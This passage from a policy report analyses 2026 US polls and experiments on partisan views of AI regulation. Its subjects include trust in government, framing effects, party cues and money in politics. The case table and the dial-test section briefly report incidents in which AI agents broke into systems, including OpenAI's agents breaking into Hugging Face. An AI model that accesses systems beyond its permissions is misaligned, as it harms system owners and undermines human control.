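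The 2021 question also explained what AI programs do, which makes its results slightly less comparable with those from later years (Pew Research Center, 2026). The national figure barely changed when Pew shortened the wording in 2022, so the explanation probably had little effect.

Concern about AI rose sharply in both parties between 2021 and 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. Democrats' concern rose 15 points while a Democrat was president, so people can evidently become more worried about AI even when their own party is in power. Between 2023 and 2025, Republicans' concern fell 9 points and Democrats' rose 5. These changes offset each other, so the national figure hardly moved.

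McClain and Park break down the 2026 answers by age rather than party. Concern rose from 47% to 55% in a year among adults under 30 and fell from 52% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Younger voters lean Democratic, so these changes would fit a growing Democratic lead in concern. But age is a poor stand-in for party, and concern also rose slightly among people over 65.

### Trust in government and companies

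Confidence in the government's handling of AI follows the presidency much more closely. Pew asked about it in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again in February 2026, when it surveyed 5,119 adults. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares the shares with little or no confidence:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
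|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | 16 points |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 1 point |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 points |

Republicans were more skeptical than Democrats of the government's handling of AI in 2024, but Democrats were more skeptical in 2026. The gap between the parties shifted by 29 points, while the national share lacking confidence rose only from 62% to 67%. Fox News similarly found in early 2026 that 63% of voters lacked faith in federal regulation of AI, about the same as in 2023. National figures can stay steady even when the parties switch positions. Majorities of both parties lacked confidence in the government in both years, so both parties share this distrust.

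The wording matters here too. In March 2025 Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively, and 54% of Republicans trusted the United States. Less than a year later, 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in "the U.S. government" to do the same job. Republicans may have lost faith in between, but it seems at least as likely that people are kinder to their country, listed next to China, than to its government. (The parties also disagreed about the EU, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted.)

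The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, shows a similar split over AI firms. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also became relatively more popular with Republicans. These gaps are differences in reputation scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the other party gaps, which are differences in shares of people.

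The newspaper concluded that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. That is hard to reconcile with its own figure that 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI in the past year. Anthropic's scores differed by only 1 point between the parties, although earlier in 2026 Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Perhaps few respondents had followed the administration's dispute with the company.

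### The polls of 2026

The next table compares answers from five pollsters. Fox News interviewed 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, according to Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Reuters/Ipsos surveyed registered voters over six days ending October 5, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The other rows come from a late July poll by YouGov and from AIPI's surveys of likely voters in June and September.

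| Answer | Pollster and month | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control is extremely or very important | AP-NORC, September | About 80% | About 80% | Small |
| Regulation should protect the public interest before promoting innovation | Fox News, May | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Safety matters more than innovation | AIPI, September | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
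| The government should formally review advanced models before release | AIPI, June | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| The US should coordinate with other countries | Fox News, May | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 points |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
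| There should be limits on building data centers | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 69% | 43% | 26 points |
| The Democratic Party would handle AI better | AP-NORC, September | About 50% | At most 20% | At least 30 points |
| Minimizing environmental harm is extremely or very important | AP-NORC, September | More likely | Less likely | – |
| Competing with countries like China is extremely or very important | AP-NORC, September | Less likely | More likely | – |

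The parties are closest on goals such as safety and human control, further apart on stricter regulation, and further still on data centers. The 26-point gap on data centers is close to the 28-point gap in September's New York Times/Siena poll. Two questions about the speed of AI don't fit this pattern neatly, with gaps of 12 and 22 points.

International coordination is the only row in which the parties' majorities clearly take opposite sides. On speed, the AP-NORC poll found majorities of both parties on the same side, but with a wide gap between them. The Republican majority is thin, and the margin of error for Republicans alone is about 4 or 5 points, so the true figure could be just under half.

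Labow describes "sharp partisan differences" over some of the government's priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress competition with China and economic growth, while Democrats were more likely to stress the environment. But AP-NORC asked about each priority separately, so a respondent could call every one very important. If a Republican wants both to keep AI under human control and to beat China, the poll doesn't show which goal they would put first when the two conflict.

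Similar shares of both parties also chose protecting workers as a priority, but Democrats worry more about their own jobs. In early 2026, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were worried about losing work to AI. So Republicans who feel safe in their own jobs may still want the government to protect other people's.

Neither party has won much trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of the people in each party trusted their own party more, and roughly three in ten trusted neither. When Fox News asked in April which party would do better, Democrats led 51% to 46%. Those numbers are probably much higher because the question gave people little room to reject both parties.

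Republicans also separate their view of Trump from their view of his AI policy. In AIPI's September poll, 77% of them approved of his work as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Among Republicans, 73% put safety first, but only 28% thought Trump did, and 42% thought he put innovation first. If Republicans simply took their position on AI from Trump, these gaps should be much smaller.

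### Asking after both sides have made their case

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefs respondents, then gives them arguments for and against each proposal before asking for a decision. This reduces the risk that people will agree just because they have heard only one side. Most pollsters, by contrast, give respondents a few seconds to judge a policy they may never have considered.

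The program surveyed 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025. GovTech's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation* gives the results:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for AI that makes decisions, for example in hiring or health care, before anyone uses it | 81% | 84% | 3 points |
| Government audits of such systems, with companies required to fix problems | 78% | 82% | 4 points |
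| A ban on deepfakes in political ads | 78% | 83% | 5 points |
| A treaty against autonomous AI weapons | 77% | 75% | 2 points |

All four gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Republicans' support for testing was 20 points higher than their support for a formal review in AIPI's June poll. One likely reason is that AIPI made people choose between a review and lighter oversight, while the Maryland program asked whether they favored a proposal. The questions also covered different kinds of AI, since AIPI asked about the most advanced models.

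Republicans don't reject every kind of international agreement on AI. Six in ten told Fox News that they wanted the United States to act alone on AI, but three-quarters in the Maryland survey favored a treaty on autonomous weapons. A treaty would bind China too, while "coordinating with other countries" may sound more like taking instructions from them. This explanation is only a guess, because the surveys were nine months apart and used different methods.

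The Maryland briefing mentions that some AI developers are worried about the technology, which probably makes regulation look more reasonable. In a real campaign, voters would also learn which politicians were making each argument, and that alone could widen the gap between the parties.

Majorities of both parties also agree on subjects other than AI after a briefing. For *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), Voice of the People, an organization that works with the Maryland program, surveyed more than 40,000 Americans on fourteen subjects, including AI, abortion and immigration. Nationally, majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies. A cross-party majority in this kind of survey therefore doesn't show that AI is less partisan than other issues.

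### Did Republicans follow Trump?

None of the reports on these polls gives Republicans' answers to an identically worded question asked shortly before and after Trump's September 14 "hoax" post, so the reports can't isolate the post's effect.

Four comparisons come fairly close:

- Reuters/Ipsos asked in August and again on September 17–20 whether AI was having a negative effect on society. The share who said yes rose from 36% to 39%, but Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, gives only national figures.
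- Quinnipiac University asked in March and late September whether people would oppose a data center in their community. Opposition rose from 65% to 72%, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Six months is a long time, and this question has little to do with an AI takeover.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down answers to repeated questions by party. Both surveys took place before the post, one in February–March and the other in June–July.
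- YouGov and AP-NORC asked similar questions about the speed of AI in July and September. Republicans who thought it too fast went from 56% to 54%, and Democrats from 68% to 76%.

The last pair of polls is weak evidence that Trump's post divided the parties, even though the gap grew from 12 points to 22. YouGov asked whether AI was "advancing too quickly" and AP-NORC whether it was "developing too quickly", and the two pollsters count independents differently. Most of the apparent change was also among Democrats, who had no reason to follow Trump.

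The Reuters/Ipsos figures are slightly better evidence. If Republicans are a third of adults, and the share of them who saw AI as harmful had dropped by 10 points, that share would have had to rise by nearly 10 points among everyone else for the national figure to rise by 3. That is possible in a month when AI researchers and executives were giving public warnings, but it would be a large change. However, the 3-point national rise could be chance, because each survey has a margin of error of about 3 points.

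Small changes in opinion among Republicans would be very hard to detect. A typical poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about 7 points for Republicans, so the margin of error for a change between two such polls is roughly 10 points. Trump could have changed the minds of 5% of Republicans without the shift being detectable in any of these polls.

The polls taken after September 14 limit how large the effect could have been. In late September, about eight in ten Republicans still thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and in early October 61% wanted stricter regulation. A third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that the Trump administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. Some Republicans may have agreed with Trump about the "hoax" and still wanted more rules, since people can give these answers without believing that AI will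 take over the world.

Even perfect polls taken before and after the post couldn't separate its effect from that of other news in September. To measure the post's effect alone, a pollster would need to show it to a random half of the respondents and compare their answers with the other half's. The Annenberg researchers could at least supply the missing "after" figure by repeating their questions.

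### Advocates' polls and easy questions

AIPI's polls deserve some suspicion because the group wants the result they usually produce. One way to check its work is to compare it with that of pollsters who have no such aim. Several have asked people to choose between safety, or something close to it, and faster progress:

| Pollster and date | Choice | Share choosing the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
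| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest, or promoting innovation | 80% |
| AIPI, September 2026 | Safety, or innovation | 76% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Safe and responsible AI, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Safety first, or innovation first | 81% |

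Balara (2025) reports the first Fox result. AIPI's figure is in the middle, and its 7-point party gap is close to the 6-point gap Fox found in May, so this comparison shows no sign that AIPI's sample or counting is slanted. Three-quarters of Americans do seem to choose safety when a pollster offers a choice like this.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. In early 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races. Its report, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, found that 81% preferred "guardrails" to no regulation, which only 6% wanted. Hardly anyone in Congress argues for no regulation at all. A voter who wants voluntary standards and one who wants a licensing agency could both choose guardrails, so the 81% figure is very weak evidence of which bill either would support.

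Other pollsters also word questions in ways that favor one answer. In late September, nearly eight in ten adults told Quinnipiac that they favored slowing or stopping AI development to understand the safety risks better. A week earlier, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI down would be a good thing, 13% called it a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. The Quinnipiac question included a reason to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, a distinction that can't be seen in Quinnipiac's combined figure.

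Offering an "unsure" option can change a result just as much. AIPI found that 19% of likely voters approved of Trump's handling of AI, 52% disapproved and 29% were unsure. Less than two weeks later, AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved and 67% disapproved. Both figures were higher because almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a side.

### What people would give up

Support usually falls when a poll question includes a trade-off. In a 2025 Gallup survey, according to a memo by Public Citizen (2026), which campaigns for AI rules, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but 80% wanted the government to keep such rules even if AI developed more slowly. Among Democrats, 88% held the second view, compared with 79% of Republicans, a gap of 9 points.

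However, slower development is a weak test of commitment, because most Americans already think AI is moving too fast and many of them would welcome a slowdown. Falling behind China is a more serious drawback, and Republicans care about it more. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, though Claims Journal considered it unclear how people ranked that against safety. The Fox and Reuters/Ipsos polls suggest that most people put safety first, since between 70% and 80% chose caution even when the alternative was staying ahead. Fox found majorities for caution in every group, but Republicans and conservatives were more likely than Democrats and liberals to prefer speed.

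None of these questions tested whether respondents would accept a personal sacrifice for safety, such as higher taxes, more expensive products or the loss of a local employer. The data center polls come closest to a concrete decision, and their party gaps are among the largest. That is a reason to expect more disagreement over an actual AI law than over safety in general, although data centers also raise disputes about energy that an AI testing law wouldn't.

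Many people also don't have firm opinions about AI policy. In the Maryland survey, 31% of respondents had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. The share was 27% among Republicans and 29% among Democrats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in October that AI was important but wasn't most Americans' main concern, and shouldn't be.

It is risky for a politician to assume that a large majority in a poll will vote on that issue. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of respondents in September said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. A Republican can sincerely hold that preference and still vote for a Republican who opposes stricter guardrails, because taxes or immigration matter more to that voter.

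## What explains the difference: framing, evidence and sponsors

Voters in both parties overwhelmingly object to fake videos of candidates, yet Congress has passed a law on sexual deepfakes and none on campaign deepfakes. So public opinion can't fully explain the difference. It might also depend on how supporters describe a harm, how well they can document it, or which politicians take it up.

### The eight cases side by side

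| Case | Identifiable victims | Evidence | Remedy | Who pays | Sponsors | The president | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips for China | No | Events (sales, smuggling) and forecasts (military use) | Export controls | Chipmakers, cloud companies | Both parties | Trump opposes many of the limits | House passed the cloud bill 369–22; no law yet |
| Sexual deepfakes and children's chatbots | Yes | Events | Criminal penalties, removal of images, age limits | Offenders, platforms | Both parties | Trump signed the deepfake law | Deepfake law passed the House 409–2; chatbot ban passed a committee 22–0 |
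| Campaign deepfakes | Yes, candidates | Events, but few before 2026 | Bans, labels | Campaigns | Mostly Democrats in Washington, both parties in the states | No leading role | About 31 state laws, no federal one |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Yes, though many never find out | Events and tests | Duties on companies that make or use the systems | Developers, employers | Mostly Democrats | Biden for, Trump against | Colorado replaced its law with a milder one |
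| Preemption of state AI laws | Depends on the state law | Forecasts of compliance costs | Limits on states | People whom the state laws protect | Mostly Republicans | Trump for | Senate removed the ban 99–1 |
| Catastrophic risk | None yet | Forecasts, plus break-ins by AI agents in 2026 | Tests, audits, licenses | Largest developers | Both parties for tests, mostly Democrats for licenses | Trump prefers a voluntary accord | Three state laws, no federal one |
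| Job losses | Yes, but the cause is often unclear | Mostly forecasts | Data and training; taxes and limits on automated firing | Taxpayers or employers | Both parties for data and training, Democrats for the rest | Trump stresses AI's economic benefits | California law on firing; no federal law |
| Data centers | Yes, neighbors | Mostly events | Local bans, payment for the grid | Developers | Residents locally, Democrats in campaigns | Trump calls the opposition a left-wing hoax | Restrictive side won 46 of 47 local votes |

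No single column in the table separates the cases that unite the parties from those that divide them. Identifiable victims don't explain the difference. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial recognition match, is as identifiable as any deepfake victim, yet the parties split over algorithmic discrimination. Chip controls have no individual victims, yet 369 House members voted for a bill on them. The sponsors column comes closest, but it partly reflects the outcome, because a bill that members of both parties like will attract sponsors from both.

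With eight cases and this many columns, it's easy to find a pattern that supports almost any theory, so it's more informative to check each explanation against the case that fits it worst.

### How supporters describe the harm

Supporters of an AI law can present the same technology as a threat to children, national security, fairness or human survival. The framing seemed to matter in the state legislatures that Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a Republican bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, which opponents denied. The sponsor then stressed that people need "to see inside the black box", and the bill passed unanimously.

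The opposite happened in Illinois. In 2019, legislators from both parties voted to make employers tell applicants when AI would review their interview videos. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity.

But the sponsors of the Idaho bill changed its requirements as well as its description. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, while the final version only gave the public access to information about it. The weaker requirement may have won over the opponents, and the new description may have made little difference.

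Experiments can isolate the effect of how a risk is described by randomly varying what people read. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them in the United States. Participants saw five headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that saw none.

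The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. The strongest sign of a fall was in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

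Individuals seem able to worry about both present harms and hypothetical disasters. Congress may not be able to address both, because it has limited floor time and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, also distinguishes individuals from institutions, and treats the effects on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Zoe Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 put hypothetical disasters ahead of present harms was about legislators' priorities, so Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't refute it. Their main results also combine Democrats and Republicans, so they can't show whether the headlines they tested widen the gap between the parties.

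In a larger experiment, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about automation and AI, and the rest read none. Among those who read none, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

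The statements didn't push people further apart. People who were initially optimistic about AI responded more to the pessimistic statement, and pessimists responded more to the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why parties, which look for issues that divide voters, had left AI alone. But the study named no real party, and by 2026 Democratic candidates had found a usable issue in data centers.

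Their experiment also shows that people can state an opinion without acting on it. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign an online petition on the subject, but only about 3% did.

The DEFIANCE Act is the hardest case to explain by framing. Its supporters describe the same harm to the same kind of victim as supporters of the Take It Down Act did, but only the Take It Down Act got a vote in the House. An emphasis on racial fairness also does not always divide people, since at least three of the four conservatives on the Civil Rights Commission approved its report on facial recognition.

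### Whether incidents changed anyone's mind

In a dial test, people listening to a speech turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds held in July and August 2026. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced them with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

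Engagious thought the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", but gave no figures and didn't say how many people took part. The firm had also rewritten other parts of the script, which now admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. And participants in the first round had supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The break-in may have made the danger more believable without adding much support for the remedies. (Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation" as a concept.)

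The best test of whether the incidents of 2026 influenced lawmakers is whether anyone changed position. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal already wanted mandatory testing, so the incidents only strengthened their argument. But within a year Ted Cruz went from proposing exemptions for AI companies to negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk. The White House also moved, from a plan built around deregulation to an accord that promised outside auditors.

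But neither accepted a strong regulator. Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill because of the power it would have given the Commerce Department, and another break-in wouldn't remove that objection. The incidents seem to have persuaded some Republicans that government should act, but not to have changed what they would let it do. Even that is uncertain, because they may have been responding to the approaching election or to the heads of the largest AI companies, who were calling for a slowdown in the same month.

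Events may have had a broader effect in 2023. After ChatGPT's release, support for regulating AI rose much more among Republican local officials, who had been less supportive, than among Democratic ones. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other influences on these officials.

Good evidence has been neither necessary nor sufficient for the parties to agree. Supporters of laws against algorithmic discrimination have been able to cite wrongful arrests and measured error rates for years, but the parties still disagree about those laws. USCC members, meanwhile, unanimously backed a race to AGI with almost no evidence that China was racing.

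### What party leaders can change

Most people don't have time to study most policies, so they often rely on someone they trust. The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of this process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, a politician's message affects only the people who notice it, and they tend to accept it unless they recognize that it conflicts with their loyalties. Cues from political elites help them recognize such conflicts. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they answer using whichever accepted messages come to mind.

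Zaller's account predicts that attentive people in both parties will move the same way if their leaders agree. If the leaders disagree, attentive Democrats and Republicans will move apart, while people who pay little attention will change less.

In the four small experiments in *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen described a social policy to students and told them which party supported it. Their attitudes depended almost entirely on their own party's position, and very little on the policy's contents or their own ideology. The students denied that their party had influenced them.

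In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2018), Barber and Pope used the fact that Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements about policy. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him in either direction. So were self-described conservatives, who might have been expected to resist the liberal statements. The result for people with little knowledge can be reconciled with Zaller's view that attentive people respond more, because an experiment gives everyone the cue, while in ordinary life many people never hear it. Trump's "hoax" post about AI could have influenced only those Republicans who knew about it.

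A president's endorsement can have a large effect on his supporters. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomized Politico experiment in which the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill he endorsed. By some measures, his endorsement had more than twice the effect of one from other Republican lawmakers. If the same is true of AI, Hawley can't easily offset Trump's opposition. But the survey was about taxes, and respondents didn't have to pay the amounts they said they would accept.

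The experiments on AI itself are less direct:

- *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) randomly told Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates. This attaches a party to misconduct, not to a policy. In one group of 1,477 people, who mostly liked the Republican Party, 41% wanted an immediate halt to the development of powerful AI.
- Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested statements by five public figures. Among voters, 60% agreed with one from Pope Leo XIV about the moral duties of AI's builders and 44% with one from Hawley that AI is "against the working man". Agreement was lowest for the investor Marc Andreessen. The statements differed as well as the speakers, so the results can't show how much any speaker's name mattered.
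- *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment that ran from August 21 to November 1, 2026, asked some participants to reflect on their economic identity before dividing $100 among four organizations. It could help show whether people judge AI differently when they think about their economic position.

A direct test would compare people's responses to the same AI bill with and without Trump's name on it, and none of the three does this.

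Polls taken over time offer some indirect evidence. *Support for AI Development* (2024) found that Republicans' average support for AI development had overtaken Democrats' by December 2024, a month after the election. Trump hadn't yet taken office, so Republicans can't have been reacting to his administration's AI policy. They may have been more comfortable with a powerful technology once their own party was about to be in charge of it.

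Chip exports are the hardest case for this explanation. Trump wanted the sales, but Republicans in Congress voted for controls. Leaders of both parties, including Trump, had spent years describing China as a rival. Counting those earlier statements as a cue can save the explanation, but it also makes the explanation hard to disprove, because most politicians have at some point said something that could count as one.

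Voters near data centers also resisted Trump's cue. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes research that may explain why. Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people rely less on party cues when they have clear information about a policy, but that encouraging them to think harder has no measurable effect. People who live beside a proposed data center know roughly how it would affect them, while few people know how a 269-page bill on frontier models would.

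Republican leaders are also promoting AI to voters who may be inclined to distrust it. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that Americans who think technology replaces workers were more likely to have voted Republican, and those who think it complements workers were more likely to have voted Democratic. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, says Republican voters are mostly "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

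Many people also haven't yet linked AI to a party. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said Harris would have done "about the same" as Trump on AI regulation. On immigration, 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans said this.

Two comparisons suggest that a bill's sponsor and its contents both matter. The Take It Down and DEFIANCE acts deal with the same harm, but people working on DEFIANCE say it stalled because Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's name was on it. In Colorado, where Democrats controlled the legislature both times, Republicans were much more willing to vote for the second AI discrimination law, which was milder than the first.

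### Climate change and COVID-19

Climate change was once much less partisan. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. That fall the Clinton administration campaigned for what became the Kyoto Protocol. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's view and strong Republicans away from it.

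In Gallup's polls, Democrats and Republicans gave nearly identical answers in the late 1990s about whether the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 they were more than 30 points apart. The Senate's 95–0 climate vote is therefore a reason to doubt that its 99–1 vote on state AI laws shows lasting agreement. In both cases senators rejected one proposal together without agreeing on an alternative.

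Democrats and Republicans split over COVID-19 within weeks. On February 28, 2020, Trump called Democrats' criticism of his response to the virus "their new hoax". In a Pew survey from March 10–16, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans saw the virus as a major threat to the health of the US population. Trump's influence had limits, though. His administration had helped develop the vaccines, but some of his supporters booed when he recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021.

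Trump used the same word about AI in September 2026, but afterward most Republicans still wanted the government to keep AI under human control. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because Pew asked how dangerous the virus was, while the AI question was about what the government should do.

AI differs from climate change and the pandemic in ways that should slow a partisan split. Limits on carbon emissions threatened oil and coal companies concentrated in particular states, and many of those companies disputed the danger, while several heads of AI companies have publicly warned about their own products. During the pandemic, officials closed schools and told people to wear masks, which affected nearly everyone's daily life. Most voters would not have to do anything under a law on testing frontier models. Democratic leaders have also sent a less consistent message on AI than they did on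 the virus. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Jared Polis had doubts about the AI discrimination law he signed.

Data centers resemble the climate case more than other AI issues do. The debate over them involves familiar arguments about energy and emissions, Democrats campaigned against them, and the party gap is already wide.

### Money from the AI industry and its critics

Wealthy donors can also act as sponsors by making it safer or riskier for a politician to support a bill. Most of the large sums go through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Political Bytes (2026) reported in May that groups tied to AI and cryptocurrency had put millions of dollars into competitive races to help politicians who would support their agendas.

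The best-known AI committee, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favors a single national standard over state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a Democrat who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, set up a rival network that favors safety rules. Anthropic gave the network $20 million in February 2026.

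Both networks planned to support Democrats and Republicans, so voters can't easily infer a party's position from their spending. The money is more likely to explain why measures with support from both parties stall or are narrowed. Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, and negotiators dropped it. Technology companies helped write chatbot laws that exempt some of their main products. These examples fit that explanation but don't prove it, because lawmakers may have agreed with the companies anyway, and donors tend to choose politicians who already agree with them.

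In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) see the same influence in Trump's December 2025 order, which they say supported industry lobbyists who wanted to avoid constraints. But Trump had other reasons for the order, including competition with China, and the lobbyists' agreement with him doesn't show that they caused it.

An explanation based on money fits preemption worst. Much of the industry wanted relief from state laws, but the Senate rejected it 99–1 less than two months before Leading the Future started. The industry's allies had far more money available in 2026 and still hadn't gotten preemption through Congress by early December. Data center developers also lost nearly every local vote in November. Money probably has more influence on a technical bill that few voters follow than on a data center that everyone in town has heard about.

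### Do only harmless measures reach a vote?

Another possibility is that the parties appear to agree because leaders allow votes only on measures that require little compromise from either party. Sponsors who need the other party's votes remove whatever it dislikes, and controversial bills never get out of committee. Vote counts will then show a lot of agreement, but only on the bills and provisions that remain.

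The state record supports this to some extent. When Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans wanted formal government regulation. The exact figures are unreliable because only about 2% of the legislators they invited took part. Still, the pattern fits the votes, in which bills that required notice and consent passed easily and stricter ones met more Republican opposition.

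Jacobson and colleagues call the early agreement a possible "pseudo-consensus", because legislators may have supported the same mild law for opposite reasons. A Democrat might see a notice requirement as a first step toward stricter rules, and a Republican as a way to avoid them. One Illinois Democrat worried that such a requirement would give employers cover to use biased systems.

But some demanding measures have won votes from both parties. Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition paused purchases by police and schools, and some Republicans voted for it after opposing a bill on AI in insurance the year before. All six academics who took part in the hearings supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. New York's senate almost unanimously passed the RAISE Act with its ban on releasing dangerous models, and the GUARD Act left committee with its criminal penalties.

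The RAISE Act became milder before the governor signed it, and the GUARD Act was still waiting for a floor vote seven months after leaving committee. Legislators can safely vote for a strict bill if someone else is likely to weaken or stop it later. Because this can happen after a vote as well as before it, a wide margin in one chamber may partly reflect legislators' doubts that the bill will survive the next stage intact.

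Leaders can also block measures that both parties would accept, and the votes then understate how much the parties agree. The DEFIANCE Act is probably one example. Polls point to others, since pollsters can ask about bills that leaders keep from a vote. Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) found majorities for its proposals in both very red and very blue states. But pollsters also choose which proposals to ask about, and respondents who approve of a government test don't have to decide how much power to give the agency that runs it.
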